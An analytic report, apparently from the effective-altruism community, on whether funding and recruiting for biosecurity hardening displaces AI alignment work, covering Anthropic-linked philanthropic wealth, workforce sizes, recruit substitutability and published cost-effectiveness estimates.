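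These sums are for every cause, from malaria to museums. They were also on paper until Anthropic became a public company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven founders held about $99 billion in stock, at the last private price, when the company published its filing in October 2026. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, which raised the value of the founders' pledge to give away 80% to $112 billion. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, so together they have 1.68 billion shares, worth $139 billion at that price.

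*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the four sources of Anthropic money at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Value on paper | Obstacle to spending it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | about $118 billion | not legally binding; founders may be unable to sell for up to 365 days |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion | no timetable for grants |
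| Company match for employees' gifts | about $49 billion (estimate) | paid in shares, on top of employees' own pledges |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $21 billion (estimate) | most holders may be unable to sell for up to 180 days |

Very little of this has reached a charity. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to groups including a food bank and a winter shelter. That money didn't come from the Public Benefit Fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Even then, some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later, with no deadline.

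It is also unclear whether much of the money will go to alignment. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) uses AI's effect on jobs as its example of what the fund might address, and says the company does most of its safety research internally. Some Anthropic employees already give to SecureBio, which is slight evidence that not all of them see alignment as the only cause worth funding.

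The expected wealth affects budgets before anyone can spend it. According to Pollard, Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. A funder that expects others to pay for alignment research in 2029 has less reason to save for it now, so its biosecurity grants today take less from future alignment work than the threshold arrangement alone would suggest.

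### A model of how much alignment could use

The most detailed attempt to connect this wealth to AI safety is a scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, by the forum user PierreChuzeville (2026), which predates Anthropic's share sale. The model starts with $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders and a conservative $10.9 billion for Anthropic's employees, but its main result excludes the employees. For the foundation and the founders, PierreChuzeville estimates how much of the wealth they can turn into cash, how much they would pay out each year and how much of the payout would go to "strict AI safety".

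In the central scenario, this gives $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028. The amount jumps because, in the model, both owners can sell far more of their shares in 2028. The yearly amount then stays roughly level until 2035, with the founders supplying a little over half.

The last step is to estimate how much money the field can absorb. The model puts AI safety funding at $0.22 billion in 2025 and assumes the field could responsibly use $0.92 billion in 2028, about 13% of the money available that year. The rest has to wait or go towards building up the field. Unspent money reaches about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The field can use a full year's funding for the first time in 2033, and its capacity reaches $14.86 billion by 2035, having grown nearly 50% a year from 2028.

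If something like this happens, a donor who buys masks in 2028 with money that was waiting for alignment takes nothing from alignment research that year. The loss comes after 2033, when the field has started to use up its savings. By 2035 it could spend about $8 billion more than the year's new funding, so at that rate the $20 billion would run out a year or so later. Each dollar spent on masks in 2028 therefore means roughly one dollar less for alignment in 2036. Anyone who expects the danger of AI takeover to be settled by 2030 should put little value on that later dollar, so the people who think alignment is most urgent have the least reason to object, provided the field can't spend the money sooner.

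That condition is questionable. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, well above the model's figure for the whole field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the model assumes everyone could responsibly spend in 2028. Part of the gap arises because Coefficient Giving counts security and fieldbuilding, and because some of its grants last several years. But the model's capacity figure could easily be too low by a factor of two. Doubling it would still leave 73% of the 2028 money unspent, so the model's main conclusion doesn't depend on an exact capacity figure.

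It depends much more on what share of the wealth goes to AI safety. If donors gave the field a tenth of what the model assumes, it would have about $0.68 billion in 2028, less than it could use, so every dollar moved from alignment to biosecurity would be a loss to alignment that year. PierreChuzeville presents the model as a scenario, not a forecast, and it can't settle this question because the share is one of its inputs.

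The share sale changes some of the other inputs. At $112 billion, the founders' pledge is 43% larger than the pool in the model, which would raise their yearly contribution from $3.68 billion to about $5.3 billion. Since capacity stays the same, the whole increase would go unspent. The date also looks reasonable. The restrictions on the founders' sales end by November 2027, so 2028 could be their first full year of giving, although they may not have decided by then whom to give the money to.

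### Where money is still short

The wealth might also shrink or never arrive. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, was a large funder of both pandemic prevention and AI safety until it collapsed in 2022, leaving a funding gap in each. Some people had already quit jobs to start projects, expecting more funding. If AI shares fell sharply, funders would probably raise their standards for grants, as Open Philanthropy did when Meta's shares fell, and biosecurity and AI safety would each take more money from the other.

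Some work on AI safety is still short of money. The Counterfactual reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000. That compares a whole industry with a single group, and the gap has since narrowed, with Anthropic giving $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Even so, The Counterfactual makes a reasonable case that media campaigns and politics could spend billions immediately, because they can use existing industries, while alignment research has only a few thousand people.

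Money that biosecurity takes from lobbying counts towards *c*, not the displacement share. Many biosecurity dollars couldn't have gone to lobbying. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, can't fund political campaigns and faces strict limits on lobbying. Individual donors don't face these limits.

For small donors choosing between the two fields, the displacement share is still 100%, however much money Good Ventures has. They may also have better options in AI safety than large funders do. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, mainly because Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund them.

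Even a small donor's choice between the two fields may not determine which one gains money. Suppose the donor gives $10,000 to an alignment group, and Coefficient Giving would otherwise have provided that money. Coefficient Giving can then give the group $10,000 less and spend the difference on its next-best grant, which might be in biosecurity. Likewise, a donation to a respirator project can free up money that Coefficient Giving might spend on alignment. To be sure of adding to alignment research, the donor has to find a group that the large funders won't support.

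### What biosecurity can absorb

Biosecurity can use some money quickly because it needs a lot of equipment and supplies. SecureBio had built a laboratory that could process more than 80 samples a week, but ran it far below capacity because of the cost of supplies, such as the disposable flow cells that sequencing machines use. More money lets it process more samples in the same laboratory. SecureBio also expects a system that could protect a whole country to cost much more than its current $17.2 million grant.

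Respirators are similar. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the whole hardening plan, apart from medicines, would cost under $1 billion, about a sixth of the $5.9 billion left unspent in 2028 alone in PierreChuzeville's model. A bulk order also takes little grantmaker time per dollar, since investigating a $100 million purchase needn't take ten times as long as investigating a $10 million one. So biosecurity could plausibly absorb money that alignment can't yet use. However, Snyder-Beattie wants to finish by the end of 2027, before most of the Anthropic money is likely to arrive. If the plan keeps to that date, it will have to draw mainly on today's budgets, and it will still need people to run it.

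Alignment research can also buy something in bulk, namely computing power. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. The Counterfactual proposes hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at the $500,000 to $1 million a year that most of them earn. A thousand of them at the top of that range would cost $1 billion a year, more than the model's entire capacity for 2028. High salaries don't help much if they mostly go to people who were already doing alignment research. But if computing power can replace some of the missing researchers, as Resolution hopes, alignment could absorb money much faster than its staff count would suggest, leaving less for masks.

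Concern about AI has also brought biosecurity money that it might never have received otherwise. SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation began with a conversation in May 2025 with someone at OpenAI who was thinking about how to prepare for AI models that could help attackers cause a pandemic. Zaremba gives the same danger as the reason for the foundation's biosecurity work.

Money given to biosecurity out of fear of AI is more likely than most biosecurity funding to have otherwise gone to alignment. A donor who fears pandemics might otherwise have given to a hospital, but one who fears AI might well have chosen alignment. Suppose donors worried about pandemics give biosecurity $100 million, none of which would have gone to alignment. If fear of AI then brings in another $100 million, a third of which would have gone to alignment, the share of biosecurity's total budget diverted from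 alignment rises from zero to 17%.

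## Whether the same people could do either job

Displacement is potentially more serious for people than for money. A foundation can save money that it can't spend well this year, but someone who spends 2027 designing respirators gives up whatever else they would have done that year. However, alignment research loses a biosecurity recruit only if that person could have done alignment work and would probably have chosen it.

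### What each field hires for

Most alignment jobs involve experiments on machine-learning models. MATS, a ten-week fellowship that trains people for alignment research, lists its winter 2027 openings in *Find your fit in AI safety research*. The empirical track is by far the largest, and includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A smaller theory track covers mathematics and philosophy. MATS accepts technical people who have never worked in machine learning if they show enough research potential. But many of the field's research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

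Hardening needs people who can make physical things and get them to the right place. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a new nonprofit for protective equipment was looking for experts in manufacturing, logistics and global health. In summer 2026, Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on masks and germ-killing ultraviolet light, advertised for up to two researchers on indoor air, preferably with knowledge of aerosols, air filtration, ventilation or environmental engineering. Building detection equipment can require more specialised skills. HELGEN, which builds pathogen-monitoring systems, advertised for an engineer who could combine molecular biology with custom airflow and microfluidics, the handling of liquids in tiny channels.

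Few of these people could move straight into alignment research, and some evidence suggests that few were heading there. Bradshaw (2021), in *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists*, argued that the field had many biologists and policy people but was badly short of engineers who work on physical systems. An aerospace engineer replied that effective altruism had very little to offer engineers, and quoted careers advice that their best option might be to earn money and donate it. Bradshaw thought the advice was out of date, but biosecurity could still take money from alignment indirectly by hiring engineers who donate. If an engineer earning $150,000 had been giving a tenth of it to alignment, and stopped on moving to a biosecurity job, alignment would lose $15,000 a year, a much smaller loss than a year of a researcher's time.

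Biosecurity also draws people from public health and national security. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on both AI safety and biosecurity, has had staff from the World Health Organization and several national and regional health agencies on its biosecurity course. The Council on Strategic Risks advertised its *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)* to people from national security, global health and international relations. These people already have careers, and most of them would be unlikely to go into alignment research instead.

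However, biosecurity needs more than engineering. In 2026 Snyder-Beattie's team published a list of ten projects it wanted people to take on. Three are mostly engineering: turning a bedroom into a clean room with household materials, making a respirator from such materials, and designing a cheap sensor to check that either one works. Most of the others involve persuading governments to stockpile masks or food, briefing politicians, raising public awareness and recruiting project leaders. The team regards commitment, judgement and the ability to get things done as scarcer than technical expertise. Good generalists have these qualities, and AI safety needs such people too.

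### Where the fields overlap

Among people who work on biosecurity, those who test AI models for biological risk share the most technical skills with alignment researchers. MATS lists nine groups of mentors under biosecurity for winter 2027, seven of which also appear under its empirical AI track. One of the seven, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on screening DNA orders and, according to MATS, has projects that include interpretability research on biological AI models. Someone who can do that could probably do interpretability research on a chatbot, so the displacement share for such recruits may be high.

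The other two groups work on physical defences and medical countermeasures. MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards* describes the physical-defence group, which studies masks and improvised shelters, including for attacks that are part of an AI takeover. A background in engineering or physical science may help but isn't required. The biosecurity work that competes most directly for alignment researchers is therefore mostly work on AI models, and the objection to respirators and clean air doesn't apply to it.

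Coefficient Giving provides the clearest evidence that generalists can work in either field. Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* advertised AI and biosecurity jobs in a single hiring round. Candidates could express interest in as many teams as they liked, and Coefficient Giving made the final decision about their placement near the end. Many of the biosecurity team's most effective grantmakers came from outside biology. The round also included chief-of-staff jobs in AI policy and in biosecurity with nearly identical duties, so a person good enough for one would very likely have been a serious candidate for the other.

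Policy specialists are less interchangeable. Coefficient Giving wanted some of its AI policy grantmakers to know Washington well, which would also help someone working on biosecurity law. But it also wanted a China specialist fluent in Mandarin and someone who understood how to protect AI models from theft. Those people would use less of their expertise if they moved to biosecurity.

Founders and project leaders can move between the two fields fairly easily, and AI safety institutions have begun to train them for biosecurity. Pivotal, an organisation known for its AI safety fellowships, ran its first biodefence fellowship from August to October 2026, with fellows working at the London Initiative for Safe AI. It planned for at least 20 fellows, invited engineers and founders as well as researchers, and didn't require experience in biology. Some fellows presumably heard about it through their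 interest in AI safety, so programmes like this could make it easier for biosecurity to recruit people from that field.

### How many people work in each field

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst biological risks. The most recent count, by a member of Snyder-Beattie's team in 2026, is about 160. It leaves out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and those whose work helps only indirectly. The field may have grown quickly, or the two figures may rest on different definitions.

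| Field | Full-time workers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case biological risks | fewer than 100 | August 2025 |
| Worst-case biological risks | about 160 | 2026 |
| Hardening only | possibly fewer than 30 | 2026 |
| Technical AI safety | about 600 | 2025 |
| AI policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | about 500 | 2025 |

*All figures are rough, and the definitions differ between rows.*

These figures suggest about seven people work in AI safety for each one working on the worst biological risks. That is close to the ratio of Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025, but the AI figures are shaky. They add up the staff of 115 organisations, so they miss researchers at universities and companies who work on safety without belonging to a safety group. The tally included 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre, but a researcher there said it had about 18. The tally may also overcount,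 since it included 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge centre, although a member thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

Company staff are particularly hard to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A full airliner would hold around three times the 90 technical staff listed in the tally for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined.

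Even so, AI safety is a much larger field than biosecurity. Technical AI safety had been growing by about 21% a year, which would add roughly 130 people to its 600 in a year. That increase would equal most of the workforce in worst-case biology. Ten generalists moving from AI safety to biosecurity would increase the biosecurity workforce by 6% and reduce the AI safety workforce by less than 1%.

### Cotra's case for switching

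Ajeya Cotra's October 2025 argument for moving generalists depends partly on this difference in size and partly on the kind of work available. Biosecurity has many fairly straightforward projects that could make a large difference, which are much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

Cotra thought the switch would particularly suit people frustrated by how hard it is to tell whether their AI work does any good, and people with a background in engineering or the physical sciences, with or without biology. Cotra also had in mind people who like solving technical problems and getting quick feedback, and would rather not do communications or politics, but aren't a good fit for machine-learning research.

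Most of these people were unlikely to do much alignment research, so any loss from their leaving would mainly affect AI policy or other safety work. That loss may be small if someone can't tell whether their current work helps. But their frustration is weak evidence that the work has little value, because valuable policy work can also take years to show results.

Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, objected that comparing existential risks leaves out other reasons to work on AI, such as improving how well the future goes if humanity survives or preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Cotra agreed that anyone motivated by those problems and well suited to them had a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But most generalists in AI were working on takeover or on ordinary misuse, which Cotra considered fairly comparable to biosecurity. If that's right, some people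 have a good reason to stay in AI, but the general advice still holds.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a more basic objection, that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology and that people rarely say exactly what they fear. Snyder-Beattie replied with the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. He told Wiblin that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and possibly plants. This answers Thorstad's complaint about vagueness better than his complaint about evidence, because nobody has made such an organism.

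Cotra acknowledged not being a biosecurity expert. The post was also partly a recruitment notice for Snyder-Beattie's team.

Biosecurity is short of people who can run large projects without much supervision, so Tyler John thinks the next three to five people who could do that, and who have no strong preference between the two fields, should choose biosecurity. Renaissance Philanthropy, which is training 10 to 14 people to design large biosecurity research programmes, similarly expects that the main shortage will soon be of people with credible plans for spending the money.

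John suspects that AI attracted too many people because it offers more status and better career prospects. A commenter suggested in reply that biosecurity had also been hard to enter, because people in the field feared spreading dangerous information and did little to recruit newcomers. John largely agreed. If that was the main obstacle, some of those who went into AI would have preferred biosecurity, and the new fellowships will let them choose it. Biosecurity could then draw more people away from AI for a while, even if no one changes their mind about which problem matters more.

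### The shortage on the other side

John also assumes that AI safety has a greater shortage of specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy than of generalists. People who recruit for AI safety increasingly report the opposite. About 20 research fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while about seven fellowships for other kinds of work should produce around 300.

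Those numbers alone don't prove a shortage of generalists, because a research field may need several researchers for each manager. The recruiters estimate that AI safety already has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists, which is roughly the same ratio as among the new fellows. Employers' experience is better evidence. Research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while generalist jobs may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are competent enough and know and care enough about AI safety. These are impressions from recruiters and organisation leaders, and nobody seems to have checked them against hiring records.

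In June 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people working on AI safety, started a residency for 15 to 30 generalists because of this shortage. They distinguish between two kinds of operations work. An AI safety group can hire an accountant, a lawyer or a personnel manager from almost any industry, but a programme manager has to understand the field well enough to judge which projects are promising. A good programme manager is therefore harder to replace, and if biosecurity recruits one, the loss to AI safety may last much longer than the loss of an accountant.

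Losing founders could be especially harmful to alignment research. The number of research fellows expected to finish in 2026 is about twice the entire AI safety workforce counted in 2025. Even if that count is much too low, many of the fellows will need organisations that don't exist yet. MATS says the field's main limit is increasingly organisational, and it now trains founders as well as researchers. If someone who would have started an alignment lab with ten researchers leaves for biosecurity, alignment loses more than that person's own work. But the same person could start a respirator company and hire ten engineers who would otherwise have worked on neither problem.

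Both fields may well be short of the same people. The evidence in each field comes mostly from people with jobs or training places to fill, and they have no common measure of how badly they need candidates. Coefficient Giving is short of staff on both its AI and biosecurity teams.

### Ten engineers and ten generalists

Suppose ten engineers and ten generalists join biosecurity for a year. One engineer would otherwise have retrained as an alignment researcher, and the other nine would have stayed in industry. Four generalists would have managed projects for alignment research groups, three would have worked in AI policy, and three would have taken jobs unrelated to existential risk. As in the earlier example, a year of alignment work is worth three years of biosecurity work, and a year of AI policy work is worth two.

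| Recruits | Otherwise in alignment | Otherwise in AI policy | Otherwise elsewhere | Displacement share | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10% | +7*b* |
| Ten generalists | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | −8*b* |
| All twenty | 5 | 3 | 12 | 25% | −1*b* |

*Illustrative values. Here b is the value of one person's year in biosecurity.*

The engineers do 10*b* of good, and alignment loses 3*b*. The generalists also do 10*b* of good, but alignment loses 12*b* and AI policy loses 6*b*. The displacement share for the whole group is 25%, below the one-third threshold, but the net effect is still slightly negative because of the loss to AI policy.

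This calculation assumes that every AI job the recruits would have done stays empty, but somebody else might take it. If the replacements were 80% as good, the loss from the generalists' move would fall from 18*b* to 3.6*b*, and the net effect would be +6.4*b*. The move breaks even when the replacements are about 44% as good. An accountant that good seems easy to find, but an employer with only a handful of qualified applicants may struggle to find a programme manager that good.

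Biosecurity organizations might also have filled their jobs with other people. If their next-best candidates were half as good as the ten generalists, recruiting the generalists would add only 5*b*, and the replacements in AI would have to be about 72% as good for the move to break even. But Wiblin's interview with Snyder-Beattie suggests that some biosecurity jobs have no next-best candidate, since many critical projects had few or no people working on them full-time. A generalist who takes on one of those projects adds much more than one who takes a job that another strong candidate would have filled.

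The same reasoning applies to the engineer who gives up alignment research. Many research fellowships reject more than 97% of applicants, so someone almost as good could probably take the engineer's place. Kairos and Constellation also think that extra researchers now add less than they used to, especially outside the top tenth. An exceptional alignment researcher would be much harder to replace.

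### What nobody has measured

The shares in this example are guesses, because nobody appears to have published figures on where people who move into biosecurity come from or what they would otherwise have done. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of AI safety leaders about whom they want to hire and which qualities are hardest to find. The survey helps show which skills are scarce, but not where a particular recruit would otherwise have gone.

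MATS reports that 80% of its fellows who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many of the rest went into biosecurity. Those fellows all finished well before MATS opened its biosecurity track in autumn 2026, so even a full breakdown would reveal little about people choosing between the fields now.

Individual careers are only anecdotal evidence. Jacob Swett, the founder of Blueprint Biosecurity, has a doctorate in nanotechnology and was a research scientist at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, according to his MATS profile. His career fits the idea that hardening draws technical people from outside AI. Joseph Bloom considered biosecurity before choosing alignment, so some people do hesitate between the two.

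Coefficient Giving may already have better evidence. It funds people who want to move into biosecurity, and their applications presumably describe the work they are leaving. Its joint hiring round also recorded which teams each candidate would consider. The proportion of biosecurity recruits who also named an AI team would be a direct but rough measure of overlap. It would probably overstate the overlap across the field, since grantmakers can switch subjects more easily than people who design air filters.

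## What published estimates say each dollar buys

No published study appears to directly compare what a dollar achieves in alignment research with what it achieves in biosecurity hardening. Two papers come fairly close by comparing AI safety with preparations for a collapse of the food supply or of industry. Other studies estimate the value of one field alone or consider what hypothetical projects would achieve if they worked.

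Published estimates use different units, such as lives, life-years and shares of humanity's future. To make them easier to compare, this section gives rough conversions to basis points of reduction in existential risk per $1 billion. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a $1 billion project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% scores 1.

### An early estimate for biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether spending money to prevent human extinction from biological weapons makes sense when the chance is so small. There are no past human extinctions to count, so they used three rough methods to estimate the risk.

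In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. Nobody had checked whether the participants were good at forecasting.

Another model started from the risk of laboratory accidents. A detailed risk assessment had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that American research on dangerous pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary.

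The remaining model extrapolated from past attacks and wars, whose death tolls roughly follow a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism, attacks that are ten times as deadly are about a third as common. If that pattern holds far beyond any death toll yet seen, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

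The paper bases its cost figure on a World Bank estimate of what it would take to bring every country's health systems up to minimum international standards, extended to $250 billion for a century of protection. It assumes this spending would cut deaths from ordinary attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone designing an extinction-level weapon would probably try to defeat medical treatment. The 1% is a share of the existing risk, so a 2% risk would fall to 1.98%.

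"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" calculates the cost per life-year as *C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*), where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of extinctions in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each and *R* the reduction in risk. It sets *L* at about 10<sup>16</sup>, roughly 10 billion people living for 1.6 million years. With the highest survey estimate of *N*, 0.02, the formula gives $250 billion/(0.02 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year.

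| Model | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year | Same, with future years discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

*Estimates from Millett and Snyder-Beattie.*

Nearly all the value comes from people who haven't been born. After discounting removes most of that value, only the survey model gives a cost below $100,000 per life-year, a level rich countries typically consider reasonable for healthcare.

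The weakest assumption, which no data support, is that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. It had little effect on the paper's comparison of extinction-level threats with smaller attacks, but it greatly affects a comparison with alignment. Even with the survey's risk figures, $1 billion would reduce existential risk by only 0.0002 to 0.008 basis points. At that rate, biosecurity would be a terrible way to reduce existential risk, but the estimate averages over a century of spending on hospitals, laboratories and disease surveillance, so it is very weak evidence about the value of the next dollar spent on respirators.

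### Comparisons between AI safety and other kinds of preparation

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with research on foods, such as mushrooms, that need little sunlight and that people could eat after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. It uses thousands of simulations with different inputs to estimate how often each option does better.

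The average inputs to their AI calculation imply about a 5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. They expected 500 safety researchers to be working by the time dangerous AI arrives, and guessed that doubling the total work would prevent 3% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Each of the 500 extra researchers would then prevent 0.006% of them on average. The first would prevent about 1.4 times the average because returns diminish. Recruiting one person now would eventually add 2.3 people to the field.

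Multiplied together, these figures imply that one recruit removes about 0.02% of a 5% risk, or 0.1 basis points. A career costs $6 million in the model, so $1 billion pays for about 167 recruits and reduces the risk by around 17 basis points. That result uses only the average inputs. The full simulation gives a range of 0.2 to 100 basis points per $1 billion, because nobody knows how much extra safety work helps. The input for the effect of doubling that work runs from 0.1% to 10%.

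In the version of the model that took some of its inputs from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, the last dollar of a $100 million resilient food programme was about six times as cost-effective as AI safety, and there was an 84% chance that food was the better buy. In the version that used Sandberg's own estimates, food was about four times as cost-effective, and the chance was 93%. The survey is weak evidence because only eight of 32 people replied, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the replies came from people affiliated with the organisation that promotes resilient food. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that this probably favoured food.

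The AI inputs are also out of date. The paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year and assumed the field would spend $3 billion in total. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If the total reaches $10 billion before dangerous AI arrives, the next dollar does 30% as much good as in the paper, assuming logarithmic returns. But putting the AI risk at 30% multiplies the result by almost six. Together, the two changes make AI safety a little less than twice as cost-effective as the paper estimated.

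An earlier paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), is closer to hardening. It covers ways of keeping people alive if industry stopped working. In one scenario, a severe pandemic leaves power workers ill or staying at home, small blackouts go unrepaired, and power stations shut down with too few staff to restart them. Water, fuel and transport then fail, and people leave the cities in search of food. Respirators for critical workers would act at the start of this chain, while the paper's interventions, such as backup radio networks and plans for farming without industry, act near the end.

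Denkenberger and colleagues were about 88% confident that the 30 millionth dollar spent on this work would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety when they used inputs partly from a poll of people at an effective altruism conference, and about 50% confident when they used inputs from one co-author. Both versions gave about 99% for the first dollar, as expected for a problem almost nobody had worked on. In a summary of the paper, they still judged AI safety more important overall and thought it should receive more money in total. The advantage therefore applies to a small, early budget, and biosecurity's budget is already larger than that.

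More recently, in a comment on *Introducing Impact List* (2026), someone who had worked on these calculations said that outside analyses found a smaller gap between resilient food and AI safety. The commenter didn't think the comparison had changed much since 2021. Much larger AI safety budgets have lowered the value of an additional dollar for AI safety, and nuclear and pandemic risks have risen, but shorter AI timelines leave fewer years in which preparing for those risks would be useful.

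### Putting the estimates on one scale

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities set out twelve hypothetical existential-risk projects costing $100 million each. The projects differed in how likely they were to have an effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how large it would be. Those that Rethink Priorities considered at least possible would reduce risk by an average of 0.2 to 7 basis points per $1 billion.

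It then compared them with charities that help people and animals now, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. A project worth about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion did ten times as much good as buying mosquito nets. These results help put the other estimates in context, but they can't rank alignment against biosecurity because they don't show which real projects achieve those numbers.

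*Introducing Impact List* describes a 2026 website that ranks wealthy donors by the good their gifts are expected to do. Under the site's default settings, AI existential risk is the most cost-effective of 28 causes. The cost is $137 per life over the next 100 years, according to a comment on the project. The site counts 80 healthy years as one life, so for about 8 billion people that equals roughly 7 basis points per $1 billion.

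This is one of the few recent figures for AI safety, but it comes mostly from language models' summaries of existing research, with some checking by the site's creator. The site doesn't distinguish the effect of an average dollar from that of a marginal one, or allow for one donor's money displacing another's. Those omissions matter more for this report's question than for a ranking of billionaires.

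The hardening plan has no formal cost-effectiveness study, but Snyder-Beattie's 80,000 Hours interview contains enough for a rough estimate. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3%. Wiblin said that his team believes the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Halving the risk would lower it by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and the plan would cost under $1 billion without its medical part.

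| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey model | 0.0002–0.008 | better health systems for a century |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 0.2–100 | AI safety research, after the first $3 billion |
| Rethink Priorities | 0.2–7 | hypothetical projects |
| *Introducing Impact List* | about 7 | AI existential-risk work, on average |
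| Hardening plan at face value | 50–150 | respirators, clean buildings and detection |

The low end of the hardening range is more than 6,000 times the high end of the 2017 range, although Snyder-Beattie contributed to both estimates. The estimates cover different work, and the 2017 one was deliberately conservative, but a gap this wide shows how little evidence there is to constrain either.

I would discount the hardening figure heavily. The claim of halving the risk presumably assumes that vaccines and drugs eventually arrive, and the $1 billion doesn't pay for those. It also assumes that people would wear the masks and that governments would hand them out in time. Rethink Priorities thought it implausible that a project could have an 81% chance of achieving 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion, but possible that it could have an 11% chance. After subtracting the harm from projects that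 backfire, the average came to about 7 basis points per $1 billion. With those odds, the hardening figure would be about the same as the Impact List figure for AI.

Some prevention work may have been even more cost-effective. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he used to put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1–2%, and that scientists' near-unanimous agreement not to build them had reduced it by a factor of two to four. If the effort cost as much as $100 million, which is only a guess, a drop from 1% to 0.5% (50 basis points) would work out to 500 basis points per $1 billion. However, scientists can only be persuaded once, so further spending may achieve much less per dollar.

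### Why a smaller risk might deserve the next dollar

Snyder-Beattie argues that biosecurity work can compete with AI work because it is more neglected and more tractable. His argument doesn't depend on any of these studies. On 80,000 Hours, he illustrated it with example extinction risks of 30% from AI and 1–3% from biology.

Tractability here means the share of a risk that disappears when spending on it doubles. In the logarithmic model, the value of the next dollar is proportional to risk × tractability ÷ spending. Coefficient Giving committed 5.4 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2025. If the biological risk is 3%, the AI risk is ten times as large, and the next dollar is worth the same in either field when biosecurity is 1.9 times as tractable (10 ÷ 5.4). If the biological risk is 1%, the AI risk is 30 times as large, and biosecurity has to be 5.6 times as tractable.

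If biosecurity is three times as tractable as AI, then at a 3% risk the next biosecurity dollar does 1.6 times as much good as the next AI dollar, so moving money from AI to biosecurity can't cause a net loss. At a 1% risk, the biosecurity dollar does 54% as much good, and there is a net loss only if more than 54% of the money would otherwise have gone to AI (assuming the rest had no other good use). That threshold is above the rough range of 17% to 42% suggested earlier for displacement at Coefficient Giving.

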